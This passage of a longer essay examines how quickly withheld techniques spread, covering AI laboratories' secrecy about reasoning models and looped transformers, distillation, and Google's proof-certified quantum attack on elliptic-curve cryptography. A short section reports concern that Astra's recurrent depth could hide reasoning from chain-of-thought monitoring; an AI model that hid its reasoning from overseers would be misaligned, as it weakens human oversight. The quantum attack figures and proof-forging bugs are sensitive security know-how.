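| Decisiveness | A small advantage usually wins | Luck matters a great deal |
| The rival's prospects | News would show that it can still catch up | News would persuade it to give up |
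| Chance to respond | Each party chooses its safety once | Parties can watch each other and slow down together |

The models disagree most about two closely matched laboratories in a highly decisive race. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the laboratories cut safety drastically when they learn each other's capabilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same knowledge can let them go slowly. The results differ because each side in the first model chooses only once, so neither can reward the other's restraint or punish its haste. Transparency is therefore much safer as part of an agreement that the parties can monitor than as a one-off announcement in the final months of a race.

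All these models also assume that a party that cannot see its rival still estimates the odds correctly. The US Air Force got them wrong when it imagined hundreds of Soviet missiles. If a party greatly overestimates its rival, accurate news about the rival's progress can calm the race, even where silence would be better according to the models. If it greatly underestimates its rival, as the United States did before Sputnik, accurate news can start a race.

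## How long AI laboratories kept techniques to themselves, 2019–2026

AI laboratories used to publish most of what they discovered. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a public paper. In 2023 OpenAI declined to disclose the size of its best model.

### From publishing to withholding

OpenAI first moved away from openness in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the largest version. It feared that people would use that version to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

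When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, but its paper described the design and explained how the company had chosen the text. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, followed the paper and released a model of the same size on 22 August, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Because the method was public, the six-month gap reflects only the time someone needed to find the computing power and the motivation.

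OpenAI withheld the method too when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. In the technical report, it gave no details of the model's architecture, hardware, training data or training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share so much in the past. In July, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis published what it said was GPT-4's design, but OpenAI did not confirm it. The design was a mixture of experts, in which each piece of text passes through only a few specialised parts of the network. Google researchers had published the basic idea in 2017, so the main news was that OpenAI had found it worth using in a model that large.

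Google changed its policy around the same time. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023 Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff to hold back papers until the company had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and requiring several people to approve them. A current researcher there told the newspaper they could not imagine Google publishing the transformer paper now.

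The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on what they disclose about their models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the questions had changed. Companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have wavered too. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, describes Meta's retreat from openness after Mark Zuckerberg had argued for it in 2024, and notes that Alibaba keeps its best models closed. Baidu became more open, citing DeepSeek's example. Open weights reveal a model's architecture, but not its training data or most of how it was trained.

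### What DeepSeek had to discover

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI showed users only a summary of these steps, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

Rivals could still infer from the o1 announcement that the goal was reachable, roughly which method had reached it and what successful results looked like. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It published charts showing that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each question. It also published a few complete chains of thought, written in ordinary text, in which o1 tried an approach, found a mistake and started again.

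DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, already had a suitable training algorithm, which it had published in February 2024 for mathematics. The algorithm has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four answers is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the steps in the correct answer more likely. The usual alternative trains a second large network to estimate how good each answer is, which takes more computation.

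DeepSeek still had to find out what to reward. OpenAI had published research in 2023 on grading every step of a solution, and many outsiders guessed that o1 depended on this or on searching through a tree of possible steps. DeepSeek tried both and reported that neither worked well at scale. Rewarding only a correct final answer and a required format was enough. Its experimental model R1-Zero, which had no examples of reasoning to copy, improved from 15.6% to 71% on a hard mathematics competition, close to the o1 preview's level. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. To fix this, DeepSeek started R1 on a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 good solutions, trained on those along with other material, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

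DeepSeek published R1 and this recipe on 20 January 2025. Other laboratories had been closing in as well:

| Date | Reasoning model | Weeks after the o1 preview |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek's preview of R1 | 10 |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba's QwQ preview | 11 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 | 19 |
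| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 |

The five laboratories took a combined 78 weeks to release their first reasoning models. That is a rate of 3.3 a year for each laboratory, about twenty times the rate at which all outsiders together rediscovered the secret cryptographic techniques. The comparison overstates the laboratories' speed because it leaves out those that failed or took longer. It also counts from OpenAI's announcement, whereas the cryptographic lags count from the secret discovery. Press reports of a reasoning breakthrough at OpenAI date from November 2023. If they concerned the same technique, OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek's January 2025 release was 14 months rather than four.

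### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI?

Soon after R1 appeared, OpenAI told the Financial Times it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation to copy its models. DeepSeek replied in *Nature* in September 2025 that it had not deliberately trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, though the web pages it had collected contained some text those models had generated.

DeepSeek is unlikely to have obtained R1's central technique by copying OpenAI. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it. Moonshot published a similarly simple method on the same day as DeepSeek, also without step-by-step grading or tree search. Within days of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley used reinforcement learning to train a small model to solve number puzzles, at a cost of about $30. However, all these experiments started from models already trained on a great deal of text,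 possibly including solutions written by other AI models. DeepSeek has not released the training data of the model underneath R1, so outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI's outputs improved it. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, cites R1 as an example of a Chinese laboratory changing direction faster than many American companies.

### Recurrent depth in OpenAI's Astra

In early September 2026, shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) drew attention to a technique OpenAI had not announced. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) identifies it as recurrent depth. An ordinary transformer sends each piece of text through a stack of layers once. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, sends it through some of those layers again before producing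 output.

The idea was already public. Raschka, a researcher who writes textbooks on language models, traces it to a 2018 paper on the "Universal Transformer". In 2025 other researchers trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), and ByteDance published one that runs through its 48 blocks of layers four times. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model released in July 2026, runs through 22 blocks twice, so it does as much computation as a model with 44 blocks but stores the parameters of only 22. The flyingpenguin article *OpenAI Astra “Secret Technique” Actually a Decade Old* overstates the idea's age by a couple of years but is right that anyone could have read about it.

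Public research had not shown that looping was worthwhile in the largest models. Going through the layers N times multiplies the compute needed for training by about N. *Loop the Loopies!* (July 2026) concluded that earlier looped models had offered no clear path to a leading model with a trillion parameters. If OpenAI had found one, its secret was in the details of making looping worthwhile at that size.

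OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra loops. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said only that the depth of computation in its current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely, but points out that the remark would also be true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers. He attributes most of Astra's success to better training and data.

The value of the secret depends on which estimate of its savings is right. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the leaders' effective compute (their computing power multiplied by the efficiency of their methods) grows tenfold a year. A technique that makes training A times as efficient is then worth log₁₀(A) years of progress. Raschka describes a September 2026 study that compared looped and ordinary models with equal computation per token and found that looping saved 6.8–18% of training compute, which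 would be worth 11 to 31 days. Kahn cites studies with savings of 50–90%, which would be worth four months to a year. The study with equal computation is the better guide, because a looped model that beats an ordinary one with the same number of stored parameters may have used far more computation.

None of the public work since September shows that a leading rival has matched whatever OpenAI did. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) appeared that month, too soon for researchers to have started it in response to the report. Nanbeige's developers had found that more than two passes were hardly worth the extra computation. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026), from October, offers a recipe for using more than two, but tests it only on models of up to about 1.7 billion parameters. In December the engineer Jason Titus (2026), in *Qwen 4 Is Looped!*, reported adding loops to an open model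 that Alibaba had built without them. Its general accuracy was almost unchanged, at 82.6% against 82.0%, but it needed half as much written reasoning on planning and bug-fixing tasks.

### How far behind rivals' models are

Outsiders cannot time the spread of a technique that a laboratory never describes, but several organisations now regularly measure how long rivals' models take to match the leaders' earlier scores. Most compare open-weight models, the best of which are mainly Chinese, with closed American ones.

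Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of how far open-weight models are behind the frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, covers hacking skills, and CAISI, the American government's testing centre, covers five fields. The newest estimate is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December 2026.

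| Date | What was compared | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Open and closed models, overall | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and American models, overall | About 8 months | CAISI |
| May 2026 | Open and closed models since January, overall | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
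| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the earlier frontier | 93 days | Raschka |
| December 2026 | Amazon Ergo and the earlier frontier | 177 days | Raschka |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 matched American models that were two months old. CAISI, which fixed its list of tests in advance, estimated that V4 lagged by eight months. V4 did slightly better than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on mathematics competitions. But on an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

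The lag also varies between skills. In July 2026 Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. A week later UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found it far behind at hacking. K3 could not use any of 41 known flaws in a web browser's code to take full control of the program, while the best American models did so with 20 on average. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models tend to be more reliable in ordinary use than open ones with similar scores, so published estimates may understate the lag.

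As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, all these figures show how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, and the follower may need more or less time than that to reach the leader's present ability. The figures also leave out models that the leaders have not released.

### Why a capability lag is not the life of a technique

A rival can have a technique long before it releases a model that uses it. Epoch AI heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic had reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, but Anthropic did not release one publicly until 24 weeks after the announcement. Even a company that learned a technique on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep advancing during that time.

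A rival can also match a model without using the same techniques. In July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4 came out, Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version performed about as well. Meta had avoided a mixture of experts, the design GPT-4 reportedly used, to keep training stable.

Differences in computing power can produce a lag even between laboratories with identical methods. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If the leaders' effective compute grows tenfold a year, a rival with a tenth of the computing power is a year behind. If the rival makes up a factor of four by distillation, a factor of 2.5 remains, and the lag shrinks to just under five months. That is close to several of the measured lags, although the leader in this example has no secret technique.

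Epoch AI concludes that compute matters most in determining who can compete at the frontier, and that copying others' innovations is probably not enough to overcome a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. It acknowledges that its evidence is patchy. But MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they have to find out for themselves what works despite rivals' discoveries.

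### Published hints and departing staff

In late 2020 Google DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 system could predict the shapes of proteins with great accuracy, but it described the design only in outline. Drawing on the demonstration and this outline, a small team of academics built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, in about seven months. It scored 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. DeepMind published its full method on the day the academics' paper came out.

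Researchers who change employers take with them much more than the outline of a technique. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, among them Dario Amodei, who had led the research behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. In summer 2025 Meta hired a large group of researchers from its competitors, including several who had worked on o1. Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored 155 on Epoch AI's capability index, against 156 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from the previous month. Meta was also spending heavily on computing, so the new staff's knowledge cannot explain all of its recovery.

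California law makes it hard for a company to stop employees from joining a competitor. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was using contracts in Britain that kept some departing staff out of rival companies for up to a year, on full pay. That is longer than the three to eight months by which rivals' models lag. But movement between laboratories does not mainly help the weaker ones, because talented people often move towards the leaders, which pay more. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

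Laboratories sometimes sue when engineers move to a competitor. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI engineers to obtain trade secrets. A judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it did not allege enough about what OpenAI itself had done, but allowed xAI to amend it.

### Distillation and theft

Distillation copies what a model can do without revealing how its developer trained it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek sometimes asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Such requests would produce the kind of material that OpenAI had tried to protect by hiding o1's reasoning steps.

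MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that they could have yielded 100 billion tokens, or pieces of text. DeepSeek had needed only about 4 billion to pass R1's reasoning skills on to smaller models. The results, on a mathematics competition and a test of graduate-level science, were these:

| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
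| R1 | 37 billion | 80% | 72% |
| Large copy | 32 billion | 73% | 62% |
| Medium copy | 7 billion | 56% | 49% |
| Small copy | 1.5 billion | 29% | 34% |

Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute. It expects distilled models to do worse on tasks their developers did not target, and thinks a laboratory that wants a strong reasoning model will probably still need to do its own reinforcement learning.

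Observers disagree about how much the Chinese laboratories owe to distillation from American models. Interconnects judged that it made at most a small contribution to Kimi K3. The investment firm Sequoia Capital, in *America's Open-Model Paradox*, agrees that distillation does not explain the whole Chinese lead in open models, but argues that it shortens the expensive last stage of turning a good model into a nearly leading one. Both can be right, since a small contribution at that stage may decide which of two open models is better. Withholding a model's reasoning makes distillation harder, and Kahn notes that recurrent depth could do so too, because some of the computation never appears as text.

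Theft is harder to study because victims rarely report it. In 2024 the New York Times revealed that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and taken details about the design of the company's technology. OpenAI had told its staff but not the public. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres while setting up his own company in China. Neither case shows that a rival used the stolen information to build a better model.

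### What export controls can hold back

American export controls on AI apply mainly to chips. Like the export rules for encryption in the 1990s, they do not stop anyone from reading a published method. They can slow a rival's use of that method. They can also delay a rival's discovery of an unpublished technique, because AI laboratories use most of their computing power for experiments, and a laboratory with fewer chips can test fewer ideas.

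In April 2026, Epoch AI doubted that the gap between American and Chinese models would narrow much within two or three years, though Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them abroad. In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap might be as much as nine months, and named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures. The scarcity of chips also encourages Chinese laboratories to find more efficient methods. DeepSeek published several of these, which American laboratories can also use.

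In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the closed models trained with the most computation. Weights are the parameters that make up a finished model. A new administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. The rule exempted published weights, so it would not have applied to R1.

### What withholding costs a laboratory

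Secrecy towards rivals also restricts conversation inside a company. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that while OpenAI was developing o1, staff had to check that a colleague was on the project before discussing it in shared parts of the office. Nearly four years passed before anyone mentioned GCHQ's encryption problem to a mathematician who could solve it. A laboratory that restricts discussion among its staff in this way risks similar delays.

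Researchers who cannot publish find it harder to build a reputation. A former Google DeepMind scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish could end a research career. High pay makes up for some of the loss, but it does not help a scientist who later wants a university post.

Hiding o1's reasoning made the product less attractive once R1 showed its reasoning in full. Within three weeks of R1's release, OpenAI began to show users more detailed summaries of its models' reasoning. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models, but not their training data or full training method.

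OpenAI's secrecy about Astra led to suspicion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines, because developers monitor their models partly by reading the chain of thought. Pachocki replied that OpenAI wanted to preserve this monitoring and had not given it up. Raschka doubts that looping hides much reasoning. But OpenAI had published too little about the design for outsiders to check, so they had to rely on the developer's word, as the critics of DES had.

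## A quantum attack withheld by Google and rebuilt in two months

In March 2026 Google announced a quantum attack on a widely used kind of cryptography that needed far fewer computing resources than any shown before. It wanted to keep the method secret without asking outsiders to take its word for it, so it published a zero-knowledge proof that the method existed. Two months later a French researcher published a method that needed about the same resources.

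### What the attack would cost

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much web traffic. An elliptic curve, as cryptographers use it, is a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. A user's secret key is a number k, and the public key is the point P that results from adding together k copies of a standard point G:

P = kG

Computing P from k takes at most about 500 additions, because a computer can double repeatedly. Finding k from P takes about 2^128 steps by the best known method for ordinary computers, far more than they can perform. In 1994 Peter Shor found an algorithm that would find k quickly on a large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built.

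The computing resources needed for the attack depend mainly on the number of logical qubits and the number of Toffoli gates. Qubits are a quantum computer's memory, and a logical qubit is one that the machine protects from errors by spreading it over hundreds of physical qubits. A Toffoli gate is an operation on three qubits that flips the third if the first two are both 1. It takes much longer than most other operations, so the number of Toffoli gates largely determines the running time.

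In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues announced two versions of the attack. One needs fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the other fewer than 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. Earlier designs kept either the number of qubits or the number of gates low, but not both. One used about 1,100 qubits but more than 100 billion gates, and another used 200 million gates but more than twice as many qubits. Babbush and colleagues estimated that a machine with half a million physical qubits could run the faster version in 18 minutes, or in nine if it did the first half in advance. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to redirect one in progress.

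### What the proof certified

Google's secret was a circuit, a fixed sequence of gates, for adding two points on the curve used by Bitcoin. The full attack repeats this addition 28 times. The proof covered a single addition and worked as follows:

1. Google wrote a public program that takes a circuit as its secret input.
2. The program derives 9,024 random test additions from the circuit itself, so Google could not pick easy tests and then design a circuit to pass them.
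3. It simulates the circuit on every test, counts the qubits and gates, and stops with an error if an answer is wrong or a count is over the limit.
4. Google published a proof that the program had run to the end without an error, which anyone can verify without seeing the circuit.

A circuit that got one addition in a thousand wrong would have about one chance in 8,300 of passing. Rarer errors hardly matter, because the attack works as long as the circuit is right for most inputs. In the faster version, each addition needs at most 2.1 million Toffoli gates, plus about 0.2 million for looking up stored points. Multiplying that total by 28 gives about 64 million, within the announced 70 million. The proof did not cover the running time or the number of physical qubits, which depend on assumptions about future hardware.

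### Why Google chose a proof

Craig Gidney, who designed the circuit at Google, had published similar improvements before. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls that he found this one around June 2025 and that people objected when he wanted to publish it. He thinks it unlikely that a quantum computer able to run the attack will exist within years, but puts the chance above 10%. If one did exist by then, some companies would not have replaced their cryptography in time, and a published circuit might help attackers more than defenders. The proof was a compromise between publishing the circuit and withholding it.

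Google did not want to stay silent either, because people who overestimate how hard an attack would be may put off preparing for it. But Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, point out that unsupported estimates can damage the public confidence that cryptocurrencies depend on. They say Google consulted the US government, and they urge other research teams to follow Google's example.

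Babbush and colleagues compare their choice to embargoes in ordinary computer security, in which researchers withhold the details of a flaw for a few months while engineers fix it. The comparison is strained because replacing a whole system of cryptography takes years. Up to 2.3 million vulnerable bitcoins are also dormant, many because their owners have lost the keys. Nobody can move those coins to safer cryptography, so an embargo that lasted until every coin was protected would never end.

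The day after the announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that other groups might soon find the circuit once they knew it existed. He had first thought of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who in 1940 calculated how much uranium a bomb would need and did not publish. The cryptographers he most respected rejected the analogy and told him that decades of experience favoured publication.

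### A forged proof in April

On 17 April the security company Trail of Bits published its own proof, which passed Google's check with fewer qubits than Google's circuits and no Toffoli gates. The engineer Keegan Ryan had found bugs in Google's program, not a better attack, as Trail of Bits explains in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*.

The program did not check that each operation in the secret circuit had a valid code number. Ryan could use an invalid number to make the program carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. The program also let one qubit play all three roles in a Toffoli gate, which always sets that qubit to 0. A real quantum computer cannot erase a qubit this way, because its gates must be reversible. Ryan's circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates.

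Google repaired the program, and its result still held. The forgery did not reveal the secret circuit, but Ryan noticed how much he could infer from the announced numbers. The hardest part of adding two points is a division, and the usual compact method needs an extra qubit for each of about 512 steps. Even without those qubits, Ryan's circuit only just fitted within Google's limit, so if Google had started from the usual method, it must have found a way to avoid the extra qubits.

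### The reconstruction

On 1 June, Schrottenloher (2026) of the French research institute Inria published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, with two complete circuits and the code to build them. The table also includes a later circuit from ECDSA.Fail, a public contest that counts gates slightly differently.

| Circuit for one addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
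|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| ECDSA.Fail, July 2026 | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

Schrottenloher's main idea was to split the division into two stages. Suppose the circuit has to divide 5 by 3 modulo 7, which means finding a number that leaves a remainder of 5 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 7. In the first stage, the circuit starts with the pair (7, 3). If the second number is odd, it puts the smaller number first and subtracts it from the other. Either way, it then halves the second number. It repeats these steps until it reaches (1, 0), recording what it did each time. In the second stage, it applies the recorded steps to the pair (0, 5), working modulo 7.

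| Recorded step | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (7, 3) | (0, 5) |
| Swap, subtract, halve | (3, 2) | (5, 1) |
| Halve | (3, 1) | (5, 4) |
| Swap, subtract, halve | (1, 1) | (4, 4) |
| Subtract, halve | (1, 0) | (4, 0) |

The answer is 4, since 4 × 3 = 12, which leaves 5 when divided by 7. Many earlier circuits worked on both pairs at once, so they needed enough qubits to hold both. In the new method, the first pair shrinks as the circuit runs, which frees qubits to store the record of steps.

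Schrottenloher took the idea from Google. Khattar, Shutty and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits*, had used it for polynomials in an algorithm for a different problem, and they credit it to Gidney. A March 2026 conference abstract with the same title mentioned that the techniques applied to the kind of problem on which elliptic-curve cryptography depends. In a revision dated November 2026, Khattar and colleagues confirmed that the withheld circuits used the same method, adapted from polynomials to whole numbers. Google had therefore withheld the adaptation and much careful engineering, but not the main idea.

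### Days or months?

Bischoff wrote in Scientific American (*Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*) that the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days. Gidney correctly counts two months, the 62 days from the announcement on 31 March to Schrottenloher's paper. The early setback Bischoff describes is the forged proof, which exposed faults in the checking program. In the third week, Ryan wrote that he could not judge Google's decision without knowing the details of its circuit, so the secret was still intact.

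### Gidney's explanation

Gidney had not expected the circuit to stay secret through the end of the year. He knew that anyone could work it out by reading his team's earlier papers and putting "two and two together", and Schrottenloher's paper supports this. But the crucial Google paper had been public since October 2025, at least five months before the announcement, and nobody published such a circuit in that time. Evidently, the main idea did not lead to a circuit until somebody had a reason to apply it to this problem.

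He also blames the publicity around the announcement. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thought the attention could multiply the number of people working on the problem by a hundred. An influx of newcomers cannot explain the first reconstruction, because Schrottenloher had already helped to design the earlier circuit with very few qubits and about a thousand times as many gates (Ivezic, 2026, *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*). Other specialists were also working on the problem. *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (2026) appeared within days of the announcement, too soon to have begun as a response to it.

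*Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (The Block, 2026) reports that Eigen Labs started the ECDSA.Fail contest on 30 May, two days before Schrottenloher's paper, and scored the entries with Google's checking software. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a hundred people took part, many from blockchain companies, and that most of the work involved AI agents. By 26 July the organisers had accepted over 400 improvements. The entrants could build on Schrottenloher's published circuit, so they did not independently reinvent Google's attack a second time. Their success does show that Google's proof had an unintended use, because rivals could use the software that checked the secret circuit to measure how close they were to matching it.

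Gidney's other main reason is that knowing a solution exists can make it much easier to find. He cites George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. This reason fits Schrottenloher's case better than the publicity does, because he set out to match Google's result and had exact figures to aim for. The announcement probably redirected an expert who was already working on related problems.

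### Announced and unannounced secrets

The same circuit stayed hidden for about ten months before the announcement and two months after it. The problem was equally hard in both periods, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the announcement hastened the reconstruction. Outsiders lacked the main idea until October 2025, so they had only between five and six months to find the circuit before the announcement. If readers of the October paper would have taken seven months on average to find it, whatever Google announced, then at a constant rate they would have had a one-in-four chance of finding it in any given two months. Schrottenloher's stated aim is better evidence. No one can rule out that a government found the circuit during the ten months and kept quiet.

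Other cases suggest that announced secrets usually, but not always, end sooner. A reader of Aaronson's post recalled that in 2017 somebody announced an attack on an ordinary cryptographic system and withheld the details.

| Secret | What outsiders knew | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Attack of 2017 | That it existed | Less than a week |
| Google's circuit, after March 2026 | That it existed, and its exact cost | 2 months |
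| Training method of OpenAI's o1 | That it worked, and roughly how | About 4 months |
| Attack on SHA-0 | That a flaw existed, and the correction | 3 to 4 years |
| Google's circuit, before March 2026 | Nothing | At least 10 months |
| Four cryptographic techniques of the 1970s | Nothing | 2 to 16 years |

Outsiders had to invent the attack on SHA-0, whereas most of what Schrottenloher needed was already published, much of it by Google itself. The Google case cannot show how quickly rivals would rebuild a technique that its owner had never hinted at, in a field where few people publish or nobody can test ideas without expensive equipment.

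### The remaining case for withholding

Gidney now thinks his team should simply have published the attack, because the proof brought negligible benefits. He is probably right about this attack. Google's own deadline for replacing its vulnerable cryptography is 2029, so keeping the attack secret for two months protected nobody. Losing the secret also did little harm, since the best quantum computers in July 2026 had just under a hundred logical qubits.

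A two-month delay would help much more if engineers could fix the weakness in a few weeks. Trail of Bits notes that security researchers commonly wait 30 days after a fix becomes available before publishing the details. In the meantime, a proof could show that the danger was real, although Ryan argues that it cannot replace eventual disclosure because defenders need the details too. Complete silence might keep a method hidden longer, but nobody would know to prepare.

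Withholding might also stop attackers who could use a circuit but not design one. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, Aaronson describes the risk that hackers will run published circuits on quantum computers they rent over the internet. The cryptographer Nadia Heninger persuaded him that the benefit of a clear public warning probably outweighs this risk. Governments would be harder to stop. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (Simon, 2026), a thread on a cryptographers' mailing list, Jeffrey Burdges wrote that a well-funded attacker could always hire people to reproduce a result like Google's.

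Less skilled attackers may soon be able to do the same with AI. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed circuits for eight tasks, and a separate program checked and scored them. For seven tasks, the search found circuits with fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than the best known figures. For the eighth, it found a new design for modular inversion, the central step in the division that Google had kept secret.

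## How rivals respond to signs of hidden AI progress

Schrottenloher had an official announcement and exact figures to work from. AI companies have also reacted to much vaguer signs that a rival is ahead. In September 2026 OpenAI heard a rumour about a competitor's work in mathematics, and four days later its AI agents had solved one of the field's best-known open problems.

### A rumour and a proof

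The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow that obeys them can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent most of a year on related problems, using AI models from several companies, including OpenAI. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), a blog post that shares its title with OpenAI's announcement, dates their breakthrough to 15 August. They proved that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down under a smooth outside force. They had not solved Navier–Stokes itself, though they believed they had a proof for an easier version.

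OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's researchers heard on 1 September that somebody had resolved two Millennium Prize problems. They set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down.

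Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, showing in about 50 hours that the Euler equations can break down even without an outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and passed the most useful ideas from group to group. About 88 hours after the launch, a group of around 10,000 agents had a solution, a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up without limit. Checking the proof by computer took another 17 hours.

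| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Find their Euler proof | |
| 22 August | Finish checking it by computer | |
| 28 August | | Starts training a new model |
| 1 September | | Hears the rumour and launches its agents |
| 5 September | | Has a Navier–Stokes solution |
| 6 September | | Finishes the computer check and offers a joint announcement |
| 7 September | Publish just before midnight | |
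| 8 September | | Publishes about 12 hours later |

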